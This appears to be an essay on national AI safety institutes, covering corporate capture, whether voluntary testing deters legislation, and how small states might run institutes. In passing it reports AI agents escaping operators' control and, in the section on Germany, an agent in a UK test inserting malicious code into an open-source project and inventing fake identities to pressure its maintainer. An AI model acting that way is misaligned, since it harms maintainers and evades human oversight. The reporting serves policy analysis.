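If an institute's drafts became milder after a company commented on them, that would be strong evidence of capture. It would be evidence against capture if the institute published damaging findings when it had the most to lose.

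In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies gain influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies affect which questions policymakers discuss. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine the management of information, and seven the high status of people who work in AI. These are the perceptions of a small group, and they concern American policy in general, not the institutes. The paper's remedies include more technical expertise inside government, which is largely what an institute provides.

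People move between the companies and the institutes. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, all worked at OpenAI before joining the institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

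Institutes can hardly avoid hiring from developers, because few people learn to test frontier models anywhere else, and someone who leaves a developer for a much smaller salary may not be inclined to favor it. Moves from institutes to developers are more worrying, because a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to treat it leniently. There is no public evidence that this has altered a finding, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had.

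UK AISI's core budget is public money, but in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on keeping AI under control, with contributions from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among others. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in February 2026. The fund doesn't pay the people who test models, so the direct conflict of interest is small. But it makes the institute and the companies partners, and each has an interest in the project being praised.

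A more practical concern is that developers can help design the tests. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It is reasonable for a company to explain what its filter is supposed to block, but testers who use only the company's list won't find harms the company forgot. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found a similar bias in companies' programmes for outside researchers, where developers act as gatekeepers and can favour work that threatens their business less. Even research on access can depend on developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert disclose in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that Google supported their project, though they state that the views are not necessarily Google's.

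The best evidence of UK AISI's independence is that it published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra while it was short of access. Its letter to Prime Minister Burnham is weaker evidence than it looks, because some developers were also telling him that governments should intervene.

That overlap makes the word "outlook" ambiguous, because developers employ both people who want to launch products and people who worry deeply about what the products might do. An institute that shared the second group's outlook would be more worried about catastrophe than most of the public. Capture of that kind might lead it to neglect everyday harms, but would be unlikely to make it complacent about the largest ones.

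Ministers may threaten an institute's independence more than companies do. Wählisch cites the American institute's change of mission under a new administration and warns that a German institute without safeguards could become an extension of industrial policy. A government that wants developers to invest could soften its institute's reports even if no developer asked it to.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

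The claim about legislation is the most serious, since it would make a skilled and honest institute harmful. It needs four premises:

1. Some people would campaign for a law if they thought nobody was managing the risk.
2. The institute's work with developers persuades them, or the ministers they lobby, that somebody is.
3. A law that would have passed therefore doesn't.
4. The law would have lowered catastrophic risk by more than the institute does.

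*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the economic theory behind the middle step of this argument. In its model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign. If they do, they and the companies compete to influence politicians, who set a binding standard. Companies can foresee this, so they may cut just enough pollution to make a campaign not worth its cost.

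In a simplified version, citizens campaign when:

q × (B − v) > F

B is what the law would be worth to them, v is what the companies' voluntary measures are already worth, q is the campaign's chance of success and F is its cost. Suppose the law would be worth £200 million and a campaign costs £30 million, with a 50 per cent chance of success (all figures are invented). If the companies do nothing, the campaign's expected benefit is £100 million, well above its cost. Once the voluntary measures are worth £140 million, the expected benefit falls to £30 million, which just covers the cost. The companies can therefore stop at measures worth 70 per cent of what the law would have achieved.

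Citizens benefit from this. They get £140 million for certain and spend nothing, whereas campaigning against companies that had taken no voluntary action would have left them with an expected £70 million. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett likewise found conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, because nobody has to pay for a political fight.

But citizens have to know how effective the voluntary measures are. Although they can find out roughly how much a factory emits, they can't observe how much a filter lowers the chance of a pandemic. They therefore rely on someone else's assessment, and they may give an institute's assessment great weight.

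| Effect of the institute (all figures invented) | Cost of a campaign | What the measures must seem to be worth to prevent one | What they are really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30m | £140m | £140m |
| It makes weak measures look strong | £30m | £140m | £50m |
| It gives campaigners free evidence | £10m | £180m | £180m |

In the middle row, citizens would campaign if they were well informed, because spending £30 million would bring an expected £75 million. Instead they don't campaign, and they miss an expected net gain of £45 million. In the bottom row, the institute's published findings make campaigning cheaper, so companies have to do more to prevent it. The same institute could have either effect, depending on whether it publishes unfavourable results and whether people understand them.

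Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested the theory on American pollution data from 1988 to 1992. Toxic releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, as one would expect if companies were responding to the threat of a campaign. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) provides more direct evidence. In its survey experiments, modest voluntary efforts by companies reduced support for stricter environmental rules among the public, activists and government officials. The experiments measured opinions rather than votes in a legislature, but the premises about campaigning depend on these groups.

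An institute could make legislation less likely and still do more good than harm. In the earlier example, an institute that saves two years of preparation was worth having unless it lowered the chance of a law from 50 per cent to below 42.5 per cent.

### Chemical companies that promised to do better

Studies of older voluntary programmes show that the public may get weakly enforced promises in place of a law. American chemical manufacturers began Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the early years no outsider had to verify that they did, and the trade association did little to punish those that didn't.

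*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 chemical facilities over the decade to 1996. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies had apparently joined to benefit from the programme's reputation and left the work of improving to others.

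A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to several years of progress.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced them by about 69 per cent, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. An explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If that explains the difference, we would expect AI developers to fix flaws that put their customers at risk faster than flaws that endanger everyone else. A flaw that lets a model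 help someone make a pathogen mostly endangers everyone else, although the developer would also suffer badly if investigators traced a pandemic to its model.

Under the American 33/50 programme, a government agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and total releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early.

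Studies disagree about how much of this the programme achieved. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) estimated that the programme reduced participants' releases by 28 per cent between 1991 and 1993. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) found that the effect disappeared in most industries after excluding two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was already phasing out. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found that participants did cut pollution, but also that regulators rewarded them with fewer inspections under existing rules.

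Neither programme closely resembles an AI institute. Responsible Care had no government tester that could embarrass its members, and the EPA, unlike the institutes, could fine companies under other laws. Still, the studies suggest that joining a programme is poor evidence of a company's conduct, and that any evaluation has to compare members with similar non-members. Nobody can make that comparison for AI, because there are so few frontier developers and most of them cooperate with at least one institute.

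### What ministers and legislators have said

If a government said it had dropped a bill because its institute made one unnecessary, that would be strong evidence for the claim about legislation. British ministers have come close to saying this, and their most explicit argument is also their earliest. While the taskforce was becoming the institute, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that the best approach was to get a full handle on the risks before legislating, and that the government had brought in experts to do so, according to the UK Parliament transcript. She was arguing for waiting until the institute had learned something about the risks, and it has since done so.

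Later ministers have used the institute to answer questions about legislation without saying that it replaces a law. In April 2025, when peers debated a law covering all sectors, the minister pointed to UK AISI's work and said that "a very robust system" was developing (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). That October, in a written answer to a question about whether the institute would get binding functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra described its research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The next month, a peer asked whether stress tests of AI threats would inform future legislation. The minister replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models, but gave no date for a bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

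The pattern continued after AI agents escaped their operators' control in the summer of 2026. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed new funding, security guidance, the cyber security bill and the continuing work of UK AISI as the government's response, but no law on frontier developers.

In these answers the institute takes the place a bill might have had, but they don't show that there would have been a bill without it. When Narayan explained in the autumn why he would not introduce one, he didn't mention the institute. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Tech Policy Press that the copyright argument overstated English law.

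The best British evidence for the objection is that officials fear UK AISI would lose its early access to models if Britain created a new regulator. On that reasoning, the institute's dependence on developers' goodwill gives officials a reason not to legislate that they wouldn't have if the institute didn't exist. Ritchie also reports hearing that Britain needs no further protection because UK AISI already provides it. He replies that a country with the world's best fire alarm still has to build sprinklers and fire exits.

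Legislators have also used the institute's findings to demand a law. In the Lords on 16 June 2026, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer took this as evidence that the voluntary system had failed and wanted the institute to have statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister cited the same tests as evidence that the system was working, answering that the institute had tested the models in advance and that the government had given companies advice, according to Westminster Brief.

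Others calling for stronger regulation have also cited or praised UK AISI's work. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that in January 2026 a minister thanked a peer for citing the institute's research in a plea for international controls on superintelligence, then repeated that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use. The Commons committee that asked in November for statutory powers over developers also praised the institute's work.

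India's government decided in its *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that it didn't need a separate AI law for the time being, and gave its safety institute a supporting role in the arrangements it preferred to one. But its main stated reason was that existing laws already covered many of the risks.

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to substitute voluntary testing for legal duties. In August 2025, while California was considering what became SB 53, the company wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom. It proposed that the state treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI already had such an agreement. The attempt mostly failed. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without that general exemption, although the act lets the state accept some equivalent federal rules on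 reporting incidents.

### What would fill the gap

Defenders of the institutes reply that critics are comparing them with a regulator that doesn't exist. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable AI systems in practice. Closing UK AISI would leave those commitments in place and remove one of the few outsiders able to check them. Developers could still tell the public that independent experts had tested their models, but those experts would more often be people they had chosen and paid.

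This answers the claim about false reassurance well, at least for an institute that publishes. It is a weaker answer to the claim about legislation, that the institute is part of the reason there is no regulator. The record from Britain and California suggests a weak effect on legislation in both directions. Without an institute, ministers would probably still have avoided a bill for fear of losing investment and products, and MPs who wanted one would have found other evidence, though less of it and from sources that are easier to dismiss.

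Rost's paper also uses a definition of accountability that is useful for judging the arrangement. It has three conditions: somebody can observe the company's conduct, somebody can require the company to justify it, and somebody can impose consequences. An institute without powers partly meets the first condition, and the danger is that others talk as if it met all three.

### Rules that would limit the harm

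UK AISI has never claimed to certify models as safe, but that doesn't stop a company from suggesting that its model has been certified. American rules address a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer whose device has been through the lighter of the Food and Drug Administration's two main reviews may not suggest that the agency has officially approved it, and the agency treats such a suggestion as misbranding. An institute can't punish anyone, but it could put the same rule in its testing agreements and publicly correct any company that broke it.

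A right to publish matters more. The institute could write its own paragraph for the system card, and the company would have to print it unedited or leave out all mention of the test. The institute would state which version it tested, for how long and with what type of access, and whether any serious problem remained unfixed at release. It could do this without describing an attack. Readers of the Mythos 5.1 card would then have known whether the tester agreed that the incident was minor.

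The terms of access should also be public. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that the American institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were unpublished, and that the announcement neither defined which findings would call for action nor set out consequences for ignoring them. Governments could publish such agreements with the trade secrets removed. They could also bar senior testers from working for a developer for a year after leaving the institute, though a long ban would make it harder to recruit testers.

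Losing a developer that refused these terms would matter if the institute was finding flaws that nobody else would find. But the companies most likely to leave would be those that only wanted to use the government's name.

Under these rules, a minister could still cite an accurately described test as a reason to do nothing. Parliament could make that harder by requiring an annual count of the serious flaws UK AISI had reported to developers, and of those still unfixed when the model went on sale. Ministers who prefer the voluntary system could use a low number of unfixed flaws to defend it, but would find a high number difficult to explain.

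## Whether the British experience carries over to smaller and light-touch states

Most of the evidence that institutes can influence developers comes from UK AISI. It has an unusually large budget and technical staff, and it gets early access to many of the leading models unless the US government objects. An institute in Kenya or India therefore can't assume that the UK's approach will work there.

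Being small and preferring light rules are separate problems. India, the most populous country, and Singapore, with about six million people, have both avoided a general AI law. A small state may lack the people to find a danger, while a state with light rules may find one but have nobody who can order a foreign developer to fix it.

### What each route needs

The ratings below are rough judgements from the British, American and Singaporean cases.

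| Route | Money | Staff | Early access to models | Home market | Diplomatic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fixes before release | $10m a year or more | A dozen specialists or more | Essential | Helps a little | High, because the developer's government can object |
| Published findings | Modest for released models | About ten testers | Useful | Matters for pressure, not for warnings | Low |
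| Technical standards | Very low | One or two people for several years | Not needed | Unimportant | Low, since each country has one vote |
| Joint work with partners | Low to help, modest to lead | A few to help, a dozen to lead | Not needed for open-weight models | Unimportant | Some |
| Buyers' conditions | Low | A few advisers | Not needed | Essential | Some |
| Expertise for a later regulator | Modest, but every year | A team that never stops testing | Useful | Important once there is a law | Some |

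Reporting flaws privately for developers to fix is the route with the best evidence, but it is also the hardest to copy. The main obstacle is probably access rather than money. CAISI had about a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024, and the next year it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI is part of the developers' own government, and few other institutes could get the same access, whatever their budget.

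The cheap routes carry over much better, but they reduce catastrophic risk less. A small state can easily put someone on a standards committee, for example, but the committee's standards don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

### India's network of projects

India announced its institute in January 2025. Its central hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also pays for computing power and training. Universities and companies join as "spokes" by taking on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

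An earlier round of funding supported eight projects on subjects such as machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something) and reducing bias (*IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development*). In October 2025 the government announced five more, chosen from over 400 proposals, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025). Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation site summarising a later official release, lists three projects on detecting deepfakes and others on medical AI and privacy. None of the projects it lists tests whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

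The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a government-appointed committee published in November 2025, call for the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and explain how existing laws apply to AI. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India keep the power to enforce the law in their own sectors, and a new AI Governance Group coordinates policy.

The committee took loss of control seriously, even though it listed "innovation over restraint" among its principles. It recommended human checks at critical decision points, and suggested automatic circuit breakers where machines act too quickly for such checks, as in high-speed trading. These measures apply to how Indian organisations use AI. The institute could tell the Reserve Bank about a danger it found in a bank's chatbot, but the guidelines don't name an Indian regulator who could order an American company to change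 its model.

By December 2026 the Indian institute seemed to have published no test of a named frontier model, and observers disagreed about whether it was operating at all. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a review from an Indian think tank, described "ongoing efforts" to establish it. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* reported in September 2026 that the government had set it up, but a week later the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. The disagreement probably comes from the institute's design, since a minister can count a set of university projects as an institute while a critic looks for a team that tests models.

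The design is cheap and draws on expertise in Indian languages that no single office could hire. But professors tend to choose problems that lead to papers, and nobody in such a network has to put other work aside when a new model comes out. A developer would also hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen campuses. If India wants early access, it will need a core team with secure computers and security clearance.

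Some of the best Indian work on testing AI is happening outside the country's safety institute. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that tests AI systems, including their safety, on Indian languages, accents and dialects. The safety institute could probably get a testing programme faster by asking AI4Bharat to add questions about dangerous misuse than by building its own platform.

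India has also sought access to the most capable models, though for a different purpose. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said India was talking to the Americans about joining Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their software. He estimated that India could do 60 to 70 per cent of its cybersecurity testing with models it already had, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). That is encouraging for countries without early access, but he gave no basis for the figure. The remaining 30 to 40 per cent may also include the weaknesses that only the strongest attackers could find.

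India's preference for light rules may be ending. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused mainly on safety and deepfakes (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The ministry had still not published the paper on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported its reason for the delay.

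A government is supposed to keep expertise ready for a moment like this. The institute can offer the ministry researchers who understand deepfakes and bias, which is relevant to part of the paper, but there is little public evidence that it can advise on what to demand from a frontier developer.

### Singapore, Kenya and the missing institutes

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). The centre works closely with the regulator IMDA, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two did a given piece of work.

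Between them they have produced much besides standards and joint tests. In early 2025 IMDA published the results of an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to elicit culturally biased output from four language models. That year it also helped to pair 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, to find out what testing a real product involves. *Taking stock*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes IMDA's method as moving from case studies to guidelines and then to formal standards. This is slow, but it means that IMDA's rules have been tried in practice before it writes them.

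Most of this concerns everyday harms. The output most relevant to catastrophic risk is the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, a list of research priorities that includes keeping control of powerful AI. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, including researchers from the United States and China. The list doesn't make any model safer, but it did involve Chinese researchers, while the Network has no Chinese member. Singapore could bring the two sides together partly because neither sees it as a rival, an advantage Britain can't buy.

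Kenya's public record consists of its part in the Network's joint exercises. It does not seem to have run and published a test alone. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, reports a concern that institutes in poorer countries will become token members without funding and training. Kenya's contribution was more than token, since it wrote fraud tasks for the Network, but it relied on Singapore to run them.

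Singapore seems to be the only country in the Gulf or South-East Asia with an institute that has a public record of testing models. Several governments have announced AI offices and strategies, but these are weak evidence that anyone there can test a model.

### Germany starts with a blank page

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute. Germany is large and subject to the EU's AI Act, but like most countries it has to design its institute three years after Britain did, with no promise of access. Wählisch reports that the decision attracted wider attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against German banks. In September four cities were still competing to host the institute.

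Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants a laboratory that stays out of regulation and studies only the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as hiring, health care and policing.

A narrow laboratory is the better choice if the only aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. A broad body would receive a steady stream of complaints about hiring software, each with a real victim, and its managers would find it hard to keep staff working on harms that haven't happened yet. But a narrow German laboratory could easily end up repeating British and American tests a few weeks late. Bitkom's members also have an interest in keeping the institute away from regulation.

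Germany could do a job that neither Britain nor the United States can, which is to test models for the European Commission. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the EU AI Office is short of staff. If German staff qualified as such experts, they could test models that a developer had no right to withhold, and Germany would not have to turn its laboratory into a regulator.

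The government also has to decide who must act on a serious finding. Wählisch asks when the institute should involve the Federal Office for Information Security, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office, and which authority could demand a correction. Germany could decide much of this in advance, based on the type of danger. Findings about weaknesses that attackers can exploit in German networks would go to the information security office, which can warn operators the same day, and findings about dangerous general-purpose models would go to the AI Office. Whoever receives a finding should have to reply in writing by a fixed date, as the US transport secretary must reply to accident investigators.

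A new institute can also cause harm through its own tests. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and weren't actively monitoring it. If this can happen at the most experienced institute, a new one should budget for containment and round-the-clock monitoring before it tests agents.

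### Thirty people and no early access

A country of ten million people whose language few outsiders speak might have an institute with 30 staff. Six of them would run the office, and no developer would give the institute models before release. The director could assign the other 24 to work on released models, safety tests in the local language, technical standards, or advice to banks and ministries.

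**Testing released models.** People expect an institute to do this work, but it usually fails at the first step, which is learning something new. By the time the institute can use a model, the developer has tested it, and probably CAISI, UK AISI and a private evaluator have too. Twenty-four people running similar tests will seldom find anything the others missed. They have a better chance with open-weight models, which get less attention, and with changes that a developer makes after release. Some of this testing is worth doing anyway, because staff who never test a model soon lose the ability to judge other people's results.

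An institute that tests models in its country's own language can learn something that nobody else would. Suppose its testers find that a model refuses to help with a pathogen in English but gives partial instructions in the local language. The developer has a reason to fix this even if the country buys almost nothing from it, because anyone in the world can use a translation tool to exploit the gap. The fix also takes fairly little work.

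Even if the developer fixes what the testers find, the fix won't affect catastrophic risk if they ask only about insults and petty fraud. To ask about pathogens, they need questions written by people who know which answers would be dangerous, and a country this size may have few such people. It could ask UK AISI to share a set of questions under a secrecy agreement, then translate them. An attacker blocked in one language can also try another, so the most valuable result would be persuading the developer to fix the weakness for every language at once, for example by translating each request into English before filtering it.

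One person working half-time could take a seat on a standards body and edit a standard for testing AI models in several languages. Companies around the world would learn from the standard, and some would follow it. But it would take about three years, and it wouldn't reduce catastrophic risk unless it set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

An institute in a smaller state could advise banks and ministries. It would mostly pass on what others had found, adding little new knowledge, but it could reach people whom UK AISI can't. After UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, for instance, a local team could have told each hospital what to patch first, in its own language and with knowledge of its software. Hospitals would probably listen, and a country that patches quickly loses less in a major cyberattack. Such advice would do nothing against a pandemic, because hospitals can't fix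 patients' vulnerability to a disease the way they can fix software.

A reasonable director might put ten people on language tests, seven on advice, six on released models and one on standards. This split depends heavily on the country's languages. Most people in New Zealand speak English, so language tests would add much less there. Te reo Māori might deserve a small team, but most of those ten people would do more good advising the operators of essential services.

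### Going it alone, sharing or joining

Specialising makes sense when a country has expertise that larger institutes lack, such as Kenya's in mobile-money fraud or Singapore's in testing across Asian languages. But an institute may use its speciality as an excuse to do whatever work is comfortable. Kenya's expertise in fraud is useful, but it reduces catastrophic risk only if someone applies the same skill to more dangerous requests.

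Neighbouring countries could also share an institute. Suppose five countries each planned to employ 15 people (all figures here are invented). If each institute needed seven people to manage it, do legal work and run secure computers, that would leave eight testers per country, or 40 in total. A shared institute with 75 staff might need only 15 people for those jobs, leaving 60 testers. It would also be a more interesting place to work, which would help it recruit when developers pay far more.

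Kore and Dhawan describe a plan for regional hubs in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America, but no such hub seems to have published a test. This may be because the governments sharing a hub would have to agree on a host, a budget and which risks to cover, and the host would probably benefit most. A shared institute is also further from each country's ministers, who may read its warnings less carefully than a note from their own officials.

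The cheapest option is to join a larger institute's work. A country could send two people to London for a year and ask UK AISI to include the country's language in tests of unreleased models. This is close to the only way a small state could influence those models before release. But developers may not allow foreign staff near an unreleased model, and what the two people learn may be too secret to use at home. The arrangement also fails whenever the host loses access, as Britain did for 17 days in September.

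The case against joining is partly about who decides what counts as dangerous. The Hindustan Times opinion piece warned that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". This is a good argument for India, which has the researchers to help shape that definition, but it is less persuasive for a country that could afford only five testers. Such a country would have more say by sending two capable people to an existing institute than by opening one that nobody consults. The 30-person institute falls in between, and should probably run its own language tests and rely on other institutes for the rest.

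### Rules for the country's own users of AI

A different objection is that a small state should put its effort into law. It can't order an American company to change a model, but it has full authority over the domestic banks, hospitals and ministries that build the model into their services. India, for example, can regulate how its hospitals use AI without US approval.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the Indian company TalentiFi-X, made a version of this argument to Business Standard. He called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and wanted rules to stay voluntary for models but become binding where organisations use them to decide matters such as credit, hiring, insurance and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier-scale model or a system in use caused widespread harm. In the same article, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company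 AiEnsured went further and asked for a regulator that could demand tests, order fixes and delay a release. Both men's companies might gain from more testing or lighter rules on models, but their arguments don't depend on those interests.

Before India's institute existed, Sridhar (2024) argued in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* that if companies can choose whether to follow an institute's standards and no regulator is working on AI, the result is the same as self-regulation. India's guidelines partly address this concern by leaving enforcement to sector regulators and allowing them to make voluntary measures compulsory later, but how well this works depends on the regulators' willingness to do so.

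Laws governing organisations that deploy AI are clearly the stronger tool against some large dangers. A regulator can require an electricity company to keep a human in charge of an AI agent, be able to shut it down, and report near misses. The Indian committee proposed a database to which organisations would be encouraged to report AI incidents without fear of penalties. That should bring in more honest reports, but a company can stay silent about an embarrassing failure, so essential services probably need a duty to report.

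The same law does almost nothing to stop someone from using a foreign chatbot or a downloaded model to make a pathogen, because that person isn't a deployer and won't follow the rules. A small state's language tests may do more against that danger than its legislation.

The objection is right about where a small state has power, but such a state still needs testers. Suppose its electricity regulator requires a shutdown switch on every AI agent that can control part of the grid. The company will say that its switch works. The regulator can check this only if it has someone who can set up the agent in a simulated control room and try to shut it down during a task.
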